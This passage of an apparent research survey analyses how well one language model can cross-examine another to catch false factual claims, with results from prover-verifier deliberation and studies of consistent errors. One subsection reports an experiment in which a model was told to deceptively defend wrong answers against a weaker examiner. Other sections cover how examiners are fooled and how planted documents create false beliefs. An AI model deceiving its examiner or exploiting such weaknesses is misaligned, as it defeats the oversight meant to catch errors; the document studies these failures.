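Cross-Examiner derives its questions from the original explanation, so it needs an explanation to work on and cannot pursue a surprising reply. The claim "an octahedron has eight vertices" contains a single triple, and the obvious question from it is whether an octahedron has eight vertices. The examinee said "eight" when asked directly, so it would have passed. An examiner that chooses its questions freely can ask about edges and faces, which are not in the claim. Cross-Examiner's patterns also look for one of the answer options in the triples, and closed-book questions have no such options.

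PICon keeps that freedom but instructs its questioner to pursue vague replies and return to old ones. A free examiner in LM vs LM asked about seven questions and often stopped before it had fully followed up an odd answer. PICon's evaluator must also prefer a reading under which two statements agree, if there is one. This should protect true claims better than the LM vs LM rule, which rejected a claim when the verdict was unclear.

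But the chains of questions are better for checking biographies than facts. A real professor knows where their office is, so "I don't know" is a suspicious answer. A model that correctly names the writer of an obscure film may know nothing else about that person. "I don't know" is then the honest reply, but it would lower PICon's internal score. If pressed for details, the model could invent some, and the resulting contradictions would count against a true claim. The questioner must also hide what it has noticed, so it cannot ask the examinee to clear up an apparent conflict, such as a songwriter being both Irish and British.

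Longer interviews cost more. A PICon interview took from 14 minutes to about three hours and cost $0.54 to $1.59 per persona. That is expensive for checking one date, though cheap for deciding whether to trust a simulated participant in a study.

### Whether better questions improve verdicts on facts

Villa and colleagues had people rate the questions. Kim and colleagues chose GPT-5 as questioner because annotators preferred its questions in 67.6% of comparisons, judged by how well the questions followed the instructions. Neither group gave an examiner claims known to be true or false and measured whether planned questions made its verdicts more accurate than unplanned ones, so neither showed that better questions lead to better verdicts.

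The 150 statements used in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* are one suitable set of claims for an experiment. They come from GPT-4's biographies of 21 real people, and the researchers labelled each one true or false by hand. The same examiner could question the same examinee about each statement twice, once freely and once following a procedure.

Some evidence that required answers can help on factual questions comes from Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*. Their method, MetaQA, has a model reword and negate its own answer, and then judge each version separately. If the answer is that baseball is Japan's most popular sport, a consistent model must accept the rewordings and deny that the most popular sport is something else. The suspicion score is

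(wrong replies + ½ × "not sure" replies) ÷ all replies

and the method rejects the answer if the score is at least one half. With equal numbers of rewordings and negations, a model that said "yes" every time would score exactly one half, so agreeing with everything would not save its answer.

On GPT-4o, MetaQA had an average F1 of 58.4% over three question sets, compared with 40.3% for resampling with SelfCheckGPT. Based on the published error rates, rejecting every answer would have scored about 34%. MetaQA's advantage over rejecting every answer can nearly disappear on a weaker model. On one set, GPT-3.5 got 55% of the questions wrong, and MetaQA's F1 was 71.7%, compared with 71.0% for rejecting every answer. MetaQA has no separate examiner, and the researchers did not compare it with free questioning.

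Asking a model about related facts can provide information that repeating the same question does not. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took facts that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts and asked it about neighbouring facts. When they exposed Qwen3 to misleading remarks from simulated peers, its accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the facts whose neighbours it knew best and by 28.8 points on those whose neighbours it knew worst. However, they scored the neighbouring answers against a key, which an examiner usually lacks, and did not test whether those answers reveal errors.

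Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DecomposeRL*, come closest to measuring what a question contributes to a verdict. They trained a model to check claims by asking and answering questions about an evidence document. During training, a second model gave a verdict from all the answers, and then another with one question's answer removed. The question's score depended on what changed:

- 1 if the verdict was right and became wrong without the answer
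- ½ if the verdict was right either way
- 0 if the verdict was wrong either way
- −1 if the verdict was wrong and became right without the answer

The researchers had first asked a model to rate each question's relevance, but it scored nearly all of them at about 0.9, including questions that led to the wrong verdict. Villa and colleagues' raters had more concrete criteria, but they also judged questions without seeing their effect on a verdict.

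The trained model has 7 billion parameters and matched 32-billion-parameter models on claim-checking tests. Its balanced accuracy was 86.3% on the kinds of claim it had trained on and 69.8% on others. The training also rewarded correct verdicts and faithful answers, so the results cannot be attributed to the questions alone. The answers came from a document rather than from an examinee.

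## Prover-verifier deliberation: how results depend on the examiner

Sedoc and colleagues introduced prover-verifier deliberation in May 2026, and it appears to be the fullest test so far of questioning with recent models. The examinee model, called the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and defends its answer. The examiner model, called the verifier, challenges the defence and decides whether to accept it. The researchers tried several examiners.

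The method decides which answers to report. It withholds the others, which a user could then pass to a stronger model or a person.

### How an examination works

The examinee picks one of the options. It also writes one sentence on why that option is right, three to five sub-claims that are small enough to check separately, and a short paragraph of reasoning. The examiner reads all this and can do one of three things:

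- accept the answer
- reject it because of a logical flaw, a factual error or a contradiction
- challenge the weakest sub-claim with a question

After a challenge, the examinee defends that sub-claim and may change its answer. The examiner then chooses again. If the examiner reaches no verdict within 12 turns, the examination counts as a rejection. The system reports an answer only if the examiner accepts it and the examinee has never changed it, because a change suggests uncertainty.

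In the paper's example, the question is how to design a kit that quickly detects a retrovirus during an outbreak. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to identify the virus by sequencing a DNA copy of its RNA, and then develop a real-time PCR kit. One of its sub-claims was that the RNA must be copied into DNA before sequencing. The examiner, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, objected that modern machines can sequence RNA directly. Sonnet conceded this, but replied that copying the RNA into DNA first was the standard, validated method for diagnostic kits. Haiku accepted the answer, which was correct.

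An examiner that looked only for contradictions might have rejected the answer, since Sonnet first said that the copying was necessary and then that it was only standard. Haiku instead judged whether the answer still had enough support after the concession. This test is broader because it lets Haiku reject a consistent argument that is missing a necessary step and accept a good argument that has lost a sub-claim. Contradictions are also a less useful sign here because the examinee is instructed never to contradict its earlier statements.

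The examinee's claim and earlier replies stay in its context, so the method gives up the benefits of separate conversations. The two models keep separate histories, but this only hides each model's private reasoning from the other.

Showing the examiner an argument can also mislead it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, judged answers to Natural Questions with and without the reasoning behind them. In 34.0% of all samples, it first marked a wrong answer as incorrect, then changed its verdict after reading the reasoning.

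### Results on graduate-level science questions

The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology that are hard for non-experts even with web access. With Sonnet as examinee and Haiku as examiner, the system reported 77% of the answers. Of these, 84.2% were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest.

These percentages correspond to 152 reported answers, 24 of them wrong, and 46 withheld answers, 22 of them wrong. The system therefore withheld just under half of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones.

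The examiner may have done much of this sorting without asking any questions. It took an average of 1.7 turns, and the number of model calls implies that this includes the turn on which it gave its verdict. That leaves about 0.7 challenges per examination, so at least a quarter of the examinations must have had none. Sedoc and colleagues say a reported answer has survived a challenge, but with the standard instructions Haiku could accept an answer on first reading. As with LM vs LM, the results do not show how much the questions added to what the examiner could judge from the claim and the argument alone.

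The paper's appendix gives very different figures for a run with the same pair of models, in which the system reported only 108 answers and 93.5% of them were right. A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), uses this run and reports that Haiku accepted unchanged 7 of Sonnet's 47 false initial answers and 101 of its 151 true ones. The fall from 152 reported answers to 108 is far too large to be chance, and neither paper explains it. Small differences between the results that follow therefore mean little.

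### Comparison with repeated sampling

Sedoc and colleagues compared deliberation with several other ways of deciding which of Sonnet's answers to report. Self-consistency took eight samples and reported an answer only if all eight agreed. In the debate method, three copies of the model read one another's answers and revised their own, and the system reported an answer if all three then agreed. In Reflexion, the model criticised its own answer and could revise it, and the system reported the answer if it stayed the same. The last column of the table is partly calculated from the published gaps.

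| Method | Model calls per question | Coverage | Reported answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation, standard examiner | about 3 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Deliberation, strict examiner | about 6 | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| Deliberation, both roles in one reply | 1 | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Debate | 9 | 95% | 85.7% | 33.3% |
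| Reflexion | up to 5 | 93% | 82.6% | 78.6% |

Self-consistency reported 142 answers, of which 12 were wrong. The standard examination reported ten more answers but had twice as many errors. It used about three calls instead of eight, and half of its calls went to the smaller model. The strict examination did worse than self-consistency, with 13 errors in 129 answers, but used about two fewer calls.

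The better argument for deliberation is that it catches different errors. The next table shows how the strict examination and self-consistency overlapped.

| Reported by | Answers | Right, self-consistency | Right, deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 107 | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Self-consistency only | 35 | 77.1% | 62.9% |
| Deliberation only | 22 | 72.7% | 59.1% |
| Neither | 34 | 55.9% | 58.8% |

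On 12 questions, all eight samples gave the same wrong answer. Repeated sampling cannot detect such errors, but deliberation returned no answer on 8 of those 12 questions. It also returned none on 27 of the 130 questions that self-consistency had answered correctly and unanimously. Requiring both methods to agree left 107 answers with four errors and used about 14 calls per question. This result is promising, but with only 12 errors to test on, the true share that deliberation would catch could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%.

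### One model in both roles

Sedoc and colleagues also had Sonnet play both prover and verifier in a single reply. It accepted every answer until they required it to challenge itself at least once. With that rule, its reported answers were about as accurate as when Haiku was the standard examiner, but it withheld many more right answers. The accuracy gap between reported and other answers was 14 points, compared with 29 for the strict examination. They suggest that a model cannot effectively challenge its own claims.

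The appendix suggests that the problem may have been writing both sides of the examination in one reply, rather than using one model for both roles. It includes a run labelled self-play, in which Sonnet apparently played both roles in separate calls. That run produced 125 reported answers, of which 7 were wrong. The matching run with Haiku as examiner also had 7 errors, but only 108 reported answers.

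Still, there is broader evidence against self-examination. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. The checking model saw the problem and the answer, reasoned about them and gave a verdict, but asked no questions. The researchers measured its benefit as

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

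Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of a different model family. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong answer the more it resembled what they would have written. The self-play run gained 14 points and the matching run with Haiku gained 19. The smaller gain in self-play agrees with the finding, although Sonnet's overall accuracy also differed between the two runs, at 80.3% and 74.2%.

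Lu and colleagues also found smaller gains on knowledge questions than on mathematics and logic puzzles. A completed sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact takes about the same knowledge as recalling it. An examiner of factual claims therefore has a smaller advantage over the examinee.

Choosing an examiner from another developer helps, but does not make its errors independent of those of the model it examines. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve.

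### Strict and lenient examiners

Sedoc and colleagues' main measure of an examiner is the gap between reported and other answers. This gap also depends on how many mistakes the examinee makes, so the table adds the balanced accuracy and the shares of wrong and right answers that the system withheld. All counts are calculated from the published percentages for GPQA Diamond.

| Examinee | Examiner | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Gap (points) | Balanced accuracy |
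|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Itself, in one reply | 22 of 42 (52%) | 52 of 156 (33%) | 13.6 | 60% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5, standard | 22 of 46 (48%) | 24 of 152 (16%) | 32.0 | 66% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5, strict | 27 of 40 (68%) | 42 of 158 (27%) | 29.1 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 42 of 44 (95%) | 71 of 154 (46%) | 34.8 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8 of 11 (73%) | 78 of 187 (42%) | 6.6 | 66% |
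| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5-pro, with retries | 10 of 14 (71%) | 40 of 184 (22%) | 17.3 | 75% |

Strictness is the easiest factor to isolate, because the two runs with Haiku used the same models and differed mainly in Haiku's instructions. In the standard run, Haiku was instructed to accept sound and consistent reasoning and avoid unnecessary challenges. In the strict run, it was instructed to challenge by default and accept only if it was highly confident that the reasoning was airtight. The strict examiner withheld more wrong answers but also more right ones. Its balanced accuracy was four points higher, and its run used twice as many model calls.

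That improvement may not be reliable. In the appendix, a run that required at least one challenge reported 101 answers with 9 errors, slightly worse than the standard run's 108 answers with 7 errors.

GPT-5.4-mini was an even stricter examiner. With it, the system reported only two wrong answers but withheld nearly half of the right ones. In chemistry, every reported answer was right. Sedoc and colleagues take this as evidence that an examiner can catch faulty reasoning without expert knowledge, for example by asking how one step follows from another.

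However, the system reported only about 15 of the 93 chemistry answers (16%). Even with all 15 correct, the true accuracy could be as low as about 80%. The system also withheld about 42 correct chemistry answers. An examiner that accepts almost nothing will let few errors through, regardless of how well it evaluates the reasoning.

### Stronger and weaker examiners

Gemini 3.1 Pro had two examiners on GPQA Diamond. The gap was 6.6 points with Google's small Flash-Lite model and 17.3 points with OpenAI's GPT-5.5-pro. With both, 97.3% of the reported answers were right. Sedoc and colleagues conclude that Flash-Lite accepted answers easily and withheld right answers at about the same rate as wrong ones.

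The counts do not support this. Flash-Lite's examinations withheld 73% of the wrong answers and 42% of the right ones. The gap was small mainly because Gemini made few errors. When 94% of answers are right, most of the withheld ones will be right too, unless the examiner very rarely withholds right answers. Flash-Lite had about the same balanced accuracy as the standard Haiku examiner, whose gap was almost five times as large.

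With GPT-5.5-pro as examiner, the system withheld fewer right answers than with Flash-Lite, but it did not withhold a larger share of the errors. However, only GPT-5.5-pro's examinations allowed retries, with a limit of six attempts per question. After a failed attempt, the examinee tried again with a summary of what had gone wrong, and the system reported the first answer accepted without a change. Retries give right answers more chances to be accepted, even if the examiner is no better.

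In the appendix, retries raised coverage from 54.5% to 79.8%, apparently with Sonnet and Haiku. Replacing Flash-Lite with GPT-5.5-pro and adding retries raised coverage only from 57% to 75%, so retries alone could explain the increase. However, retries lowered the accuracy of the reported answers from 93.5% to 88.6% in the appendix, whereas accuracy stayed at 97.3% with GPT-5.5-pro, which slightly favours the stronger examiner. But the comparison is based on 11 wrong answers in one run and 14 in the other, and the stronger examiner used about 29 calls per question instead of four.

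GPQA Diamond has become too easy for this kind of test. As of September 2026, the top model in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking had answered 95.45% of questions correctly, which leaves only about nine errors for an examiner to find. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

Researchers need to pair many examiners with many examinees to separate their effects. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Variation in Verification*, where each of 15 models judged answers from all 15, without asking questions. Models that were better at solving the problems were generally better at judging answers to them, but greater ability brought little or no improvement on the hardest problems. Examiners often worked out their own answer for comparison, and could reject a correct answer when their own was wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved this mistake.

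The examinee's ability mattered too. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models more often made superficial errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason from it consistently. Such consistent errors are a particular problem for cross-examination, which relies mainly on contradictions as evidence.

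### Results on harder questions

Sedoc and colleagues also tested three pairs of models on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of very difficult academic questions. The last two columns come from the follow-up and refer to the examinee's initial answers.

| Examinee | Examiner | All answers that were right | Reported answers that were right | Gap (points) | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
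|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 20.1% | 15.2% | −7.1 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 41.4% | +4.3 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.6% | 59.0% | +27.9 | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

With Haiku as examiner, the reported answers were less accurate than the others. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to Haiku's lack of knowledge. They argue that it could challenge an answer only if it partly understood the subject, and that it accepted what it could not evaluate at all. Answers to the hardest questions, on which Sonnet was most often wrong, would then be the ones that passed.

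Zhang and colleagues are more cautious in the follow-up. They give the gap a 95% interval of −13.9 to +0.1 points, so it may be zero, and they call the lack of knowledge one possible explanation. Haiku also didn't accept answers especially readily, since the system reported only 31% of them, the lowest share of the three pairs. The safest conclusion is that Haiku's verdicts did no better than chance at selecting right answers. Researchers could test the explanation by asking Haiku the same questions and checking whether it accepted more answers on subjects where its own answers were less accurate.

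The examiner and the examinee both changed, so the rise from −7.1 to +27.9 is not strong evidence for using a better examiner. GPT-5.5 was right more than twice as often as Sonnet. Gemini accepted 37% of false claims and Haiku 32%, so the improvement came entirely from true claims, of which Gemini accepted 73% and Haiku 25%. Gemini may have been a better judge but faced more convincing errors, as the results from Zhou and colleagues would suggest. The experiment cannot confirm this, because neither examiner questioned the other's examinee.

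The middle pair adds little. The follow-up could not recalculate its 4.3-point gap because the records do not show when the examinee changed its answer.

Even for the best pair, 41% of the answers it reported were wrong. Its results also varied by subject. In mathematics, 76.7% of the answers it reported were right, compared with 27.6% of those it did not report. In engineering, 31.2% of the reported answers were right (5 of 16), compared with 55.6% of the others (5 of 9), but these samples are small.

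Calculating the gap requires knowing which answers are correct, as the follow-up acknowledges. Without an answer key, a vanishing gap therefore cannot warn users that the questions are too hard for the examiner, contrary to what Sedoc and colleagues suggest. Users would first have to test the pair on similar questions with known answers.

### Examinees told to defend a wrong answer

The follow-up also tested deliberate deception on GPQA Diamond. The researchers gave Sonnet the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one, without telling Haiku, the examiner. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 examinations, or 6.1%. In a second version, the researchers also told Sonnet that the examiner was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18 wrong answers, or 9.1%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

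In the ordinary run, Haiku had accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 errors, or 15%. It therefore seems to have caught deliberate falsehoods at least as well as ordinary errors, much as ChatGPT did in LM vs LM. Like the LM vs LM test, the test with deliberate falsehoods included no true claims, and in the ordinary run a third of Sonnet's true initial answers were not accepted unchanged.

### Why more rounds do not guarantee fewer errors

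Deliberation takes its structure from interactive proofs, a part of theoretical computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. In the ideal case, a false claim has a probability of at most q of surviving each round. The probability that it survives T rounds is then at most

q^T

If q is 0.5, five rounds reduce the probability to 3%. If q is 0.8, five rounds reduce it to 33% and twelve to 7%. Even a weak examiner could therefore become reliable by asking enough questions. Sedoc and colleagues say this guarantee does not hold for language models, so they measured the results instead.

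One reason is that the bound requires every round to be as likely as the first to catch the false claims that remain. Repeated questions to one model need not work that way. As an invented example, suppose that half of an examinee's false claims are guesses, which survive each round 60% of the time, and the other half are falsehoods it has learned so thoroughly that they always survive. In the first round, 80% of false claims survive. If each later round were equally effective, only 7% would survive twelve rounds. The actual share is

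½ × 0.6^12 + ½ × 1 ≈ 50%

The early rounds eliminate nearly all the guesses, and the later ones have nothing left to catch.

The stopping rule is another reason. In the ideal case, a claim must pass all T rounds, but in deliberation a single acceptance ends the examination. Suppose that on each turn the examiner accepts a false claim 20% of the time, rejects it 20% of the time and otherwise asks a question. With a limit of one turn, it accepts 20% of false claims. With a limit of twelve, it accepts 50%, because each question leads to another turn on which it can accept the claim.

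In the appendix, retries increased the number of reported answers from 108 to 158, but the number of wrong answers among them also rose, from 7 to 18.

Zhang and colleagues show what a real guarantee would take. The examiner must use checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the examinee replies, and may accept only after enough of them have passed. The rounds don't have to be independent, but the bound must hold after every possible course of the conversation. The examiner can also make mistakes. If it carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, the chance that a false claim passes rises from q to at most

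1 − c × (1 − q)

The main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists 100 requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, and checks one at random in each round. If the schedule has a conflict, a correct check has at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. If c, the chance that a check is correct, is 0.9, a false claim can have up to a 99.1% chance of passing a round. Reducing the chance of accepting a false claim to 5% then takes 332 passed checks, which is far more than the 20 rounds the example allows and slower than checking all 100 requirements once.

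The guarantee is more practical if each check is powerful. To test whether a proposed product of two matrices is right, an examiner can multiply both sides by a random vector of zeros and ones. This exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so five checks are enough even with a small allowance for mistakes. But more checks also give a true claim more chances to fail, and these five guarantee only a 91% chance that the examiner accepts it.

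A claim about who wrote a film or where a composer was born rarely comes with a complete list of requirements that an examiner could sample. The examiners in the deliberation experiments chose their own questions, and nobody knows how likely each one was to expose an error.

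## False answers that stay consistent under questioning

A contradiction can expose a false claim only if the examinee says something that conflicts with it. Many factual errors produce no such conflict, as *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) notes. In snowballing, a model rejects its own falsehood when asked about it in a new conversation, but it repeats other falsehoods in every conversation. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these self-consistent errors and measure how common they are and how well existing detectors find them. They tested repeated sampling and three other kinds of detector but not cross-examination, so only some of their results carry over to it.

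### Sorting errors by repetition

Tan and colleagues first had each model answer every question with randomness turned off. When this main answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers with moderate randomness. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the main answer, and as inconsistent otherwise.

The definition is strict because all 15 samples must match. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time, and the samples are independent, all 15 will match only 46% of the time (0.95^15), so more than half of such errors would count as inconsistent. But an examiner that repeated the question three times would get a different answer only 14% of the time. Because a cross-examiner asks far fewer than 15 versions of one question, the definition leaves out many errors that are stable in practice.

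The study tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a large model makes 100 of each. An examiner that catches every inconsistent error and no others would have a recall of 75% on the small model and 50% on the large one, even though its questions were equally good.

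When a model answers "I don't know" instead of guessing, most of its remaining errors are confident ones, according to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026). A larger share of its errors may therefore stay consistent under questioning.

Other studies give a rough idea of how often false answers stay consistent. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B produced ten identical responses for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed data from a graduate course whose 53 members had collected 50 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases and 52% of all cases, so strong agreement was almost no evidence that GPT-4.1 was right.

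These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary factual questions. GPQA Diamond is very hard and has only four options per question. Ding also found that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain option positions.

### Where stable errors come from

Tan and colleagues did not establish the causes but suggested common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. There is now evidence for several causes.

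One source of consistent false answers is word association. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) sorted factual questions by how often the names in the question and the answer occur together. The stronger the association, the more confident the model was and the more its ten answers to a question agreed, even when they were wrong. When the association was strongest, most of the detectors tested did little better than chance at identifying false answers.

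False documents in the training data can also cause a model to give false answers consistently. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on synthetic documents that stated false facts. A Llama model adopted the false beliefs even in many domains where it rated the documents as highly likely to be machine-written.

A third cause is how developers train models to reason. In a common form of this training, the model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. If the answer is right, the training rewards the whole text, including any false statements in the reasoning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a response that places Mount Everest in Arizona, retracts the statement, and then correctly gives Mount Everest as the answer.

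They trained six open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and collected false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as one option, and put it to versions of the model saved during training. The memorisation score is

average rate of choosing the falsehood after the update − rate just before it

The score averaged 4.83 points for falsehoods that the training had rewarded and 0.17 points for falsehoods from questions that the models never trained on. Retracting a false statement changed the score by at most 0.18 points in any model. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, perhaps because the training gives a larger reward to a correct answer when few attempts succeed. The models also became 7 points less likely to choose "none of the above" when the falsehood was among the options. A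 second pass through the training data did not erase what they had memorised.

This explains how a model can acquire false facts that nobody taught it, but not why it would repeat one every time. Atmakuru and Goyal warn that a model that chooses a falsehood from a list would not necessarily volunteer it. The models also became more likely to generate the false statements as text, but the researchers did not sample repeated answers to check whether the models gave the same false answer consistently.

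Reasoning before answering also makes errors more alike, even without further training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that nothing else differed. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers picked at random would be the same. If there are n wrong answers, and n_a of them give the particular answer a, this chance is

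C = sum over all a of n_a × (n_a − 1) ÷ (n × (n − 1))

With six wrong answers, four of one kind and two of another, C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ (6 × 5), or 47%.

Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 points. On GPQA Diamond, C rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. The increase was almost as large when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. But reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14%. The problems were mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so the effect may differ for facts recalled from memory. If the effect is the same, a reasoning examinee will make fewer false claims, but asking it the same question again will expose a smaller share of them.

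### How well detectors find stable errors

Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and question collection. Both had equal numbers of right and wrong answers for comparison across sets, but one contained only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones. They tested four families of detector on them:

- **Word probability** averages the log-probabilities that the model assigned to the pieces of its answer.
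- **Self-judgement** shows the model its answer and measures the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether the answer is true or false.
- **Semantic entropy** draws ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.
- **A probe** is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise errors from the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text.

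The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over four models and both question collections.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 56.3 | 75.4 |
| Self-judgement | 66.4 | 78.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 46.3 | 88.2 |
| Probe, trained on the other collection | 74.9 | 88.6 |
| The same, with a second model | 82.8 | 92.2 |
| Probe, trained on the same collection | 80.7 | 90.9 |
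| The same, with a second model | 86.4 | 93.7 |

Semantic entropy did worse than chance on self-consistent errors, largely because the researchers selected errors that hardly vary. Some right answers do vary, so a detector that looks for variation scores them as more likely to be wrong than the errors. The declines for the other detectors are more informative because the selection did not guarantee them.

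Self-judgement is the closest of the four to cross-examination, since it involves asking the model about its own claim. Its AUROC fell by 12 points on self-consistent errors but stayed above chance, so some of the models had information that a wrong answer was doubtful even though they gave it every time. Asking for something other than the same answer may bring out that information.

### Rewording the question or changing the subject

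Cohen and colleagues' examiners often just rephrased the claim, which seems unlikely to work much better than repeating the same question. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared rewording with repetition on six sets of questions and tasks, averaging over 16 models. On all six, agreement among answers to reworded questions was a slightly worse guide to correctness than agreement among repeated answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC was 77.3% for rewording and 79.2% for repetition.

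Wu and colleagues' own method, which they liken to cross-examination, puts an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before the question and measures how much the answers change. For example, before asking which EP Rosalía released in 2019, it states that an artist might release an EP in any year. The method reached 82.3% on SimpleQA, so changing the context exposed errors slightly better than repeating the question did. However, Wu and colleagues did not score self-consistent errors separately, and an error that persists across 15 samples may well persist when a sentence is added.

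A question about a related fact changes the input more. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures are hard or impossible to detect without comparing a model's responses to different inputs. In the octahedron examination, for example, ChatGPT repeated the wrong number of vertices but gave numbers of faces and edges that did not fit that number.

Whether cross-examination exposes an error depends partly on where the error came from. If the model memorised a single falsehood from its own reasoning, it may still know the surrounding facts correctly, so a question about them could produce a contradiction. If it learned the falsehood from many documents, it may also have learned related claims that agree with it. The examiner cannot identify the error's source from the claim alone.

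### What neighbouring facts reveal

Xu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on related facts. They chose 2,000 facts that do not change over time and had a language model write about eight related questions for each. There are three kinds:

- **Entity prerequisites** ask, yes or no, about an attribute of the correct answer, such as whether Belfast is in Waldo County, Maine.
- **Logical implications** ask, yes or no, about something that must follow if the answer is correct, such as whether an event happened after a certain date.
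- **Thematic associations** are multiple-choice questions in which the model has to tell the correct answer apart from similar people, places or things.

Each question names its subject, so it makes sense in a separate conversation. The researchers checked the questions with other models and a web search, and kept only those that at least two of three human experts approved.

The score for a fact combines the main question with its neighbours:

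score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is how often the model gives the correct main answer, and p₁ to pₘ are how often it answers each of the m related questions correctly. The second part is the geometric mean. If the main answer is right every time and three related answers are right 90%, 90% and 40% of the time, the score is

1 × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4)^(1/3) ≈ 0.69

An ordinary average of the three rates would be 0.73. The geometric mean penalises a low rate more heavily, and the score falls to zero if the model always gets even one related question wrong.

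The formula requires the correct answer to every question, including the main one. If the model gives the same false main answer every time, p = 0 for that question and the score is zero, however accurately it answers the related questions. An examiner with no answer key can check only whether the related answers are consistent with the claim and with one another.

The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts and used the score to predict which ones it would still answer correctly when given misleading context. In one test, simulated participants gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about a similar but wrong subject. In the other, the misleading material was attributed to sources ranging from friends to academic papers.

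In a pilot with 995 such facts, a unanimous wrong answer from the simulated participants reduced Qwen3's accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. The main experiment used less interference and compared the highest-scoring 35% of facts with the lowest-scoring 35%. Across four models, the simulated participants reduced accuracy by 11% to 19% on the high-scoring facts and 23% to 29% on the low-scoring ones. Misleading sources reduced it by 12% to 15% and 19% to 24%, respectively. A language model also rated the high-scoring facts as more widely known and easier, so familiarity may explain part of the difference.

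These results show that a model can give the same answer 30 times and still hold it weakly, but every main answer in the tests was true. An examiner can use related answers to catch self-consistent errors only if those answers conflict with stable false claims more often than with stable true ones. Xu and colleagues did not measure this.

The case studies show how true claims can fail the check. One of the tested models correctly answered Belfast every time it was asked in which city in Waldo County a railroad began, but when asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered no. An examiner would have found a contradiction and might have rejected a true claim. In another case, a model correctly named Queen Emma as co-founder of a hospital in Hawaii, then denied that she is remembered as the founder of one.

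In the three cases the paper prints, all four wrong related answers were "no" to a yes-or-no question. An open question, such as which county Belfast is in, might have avoided the error.

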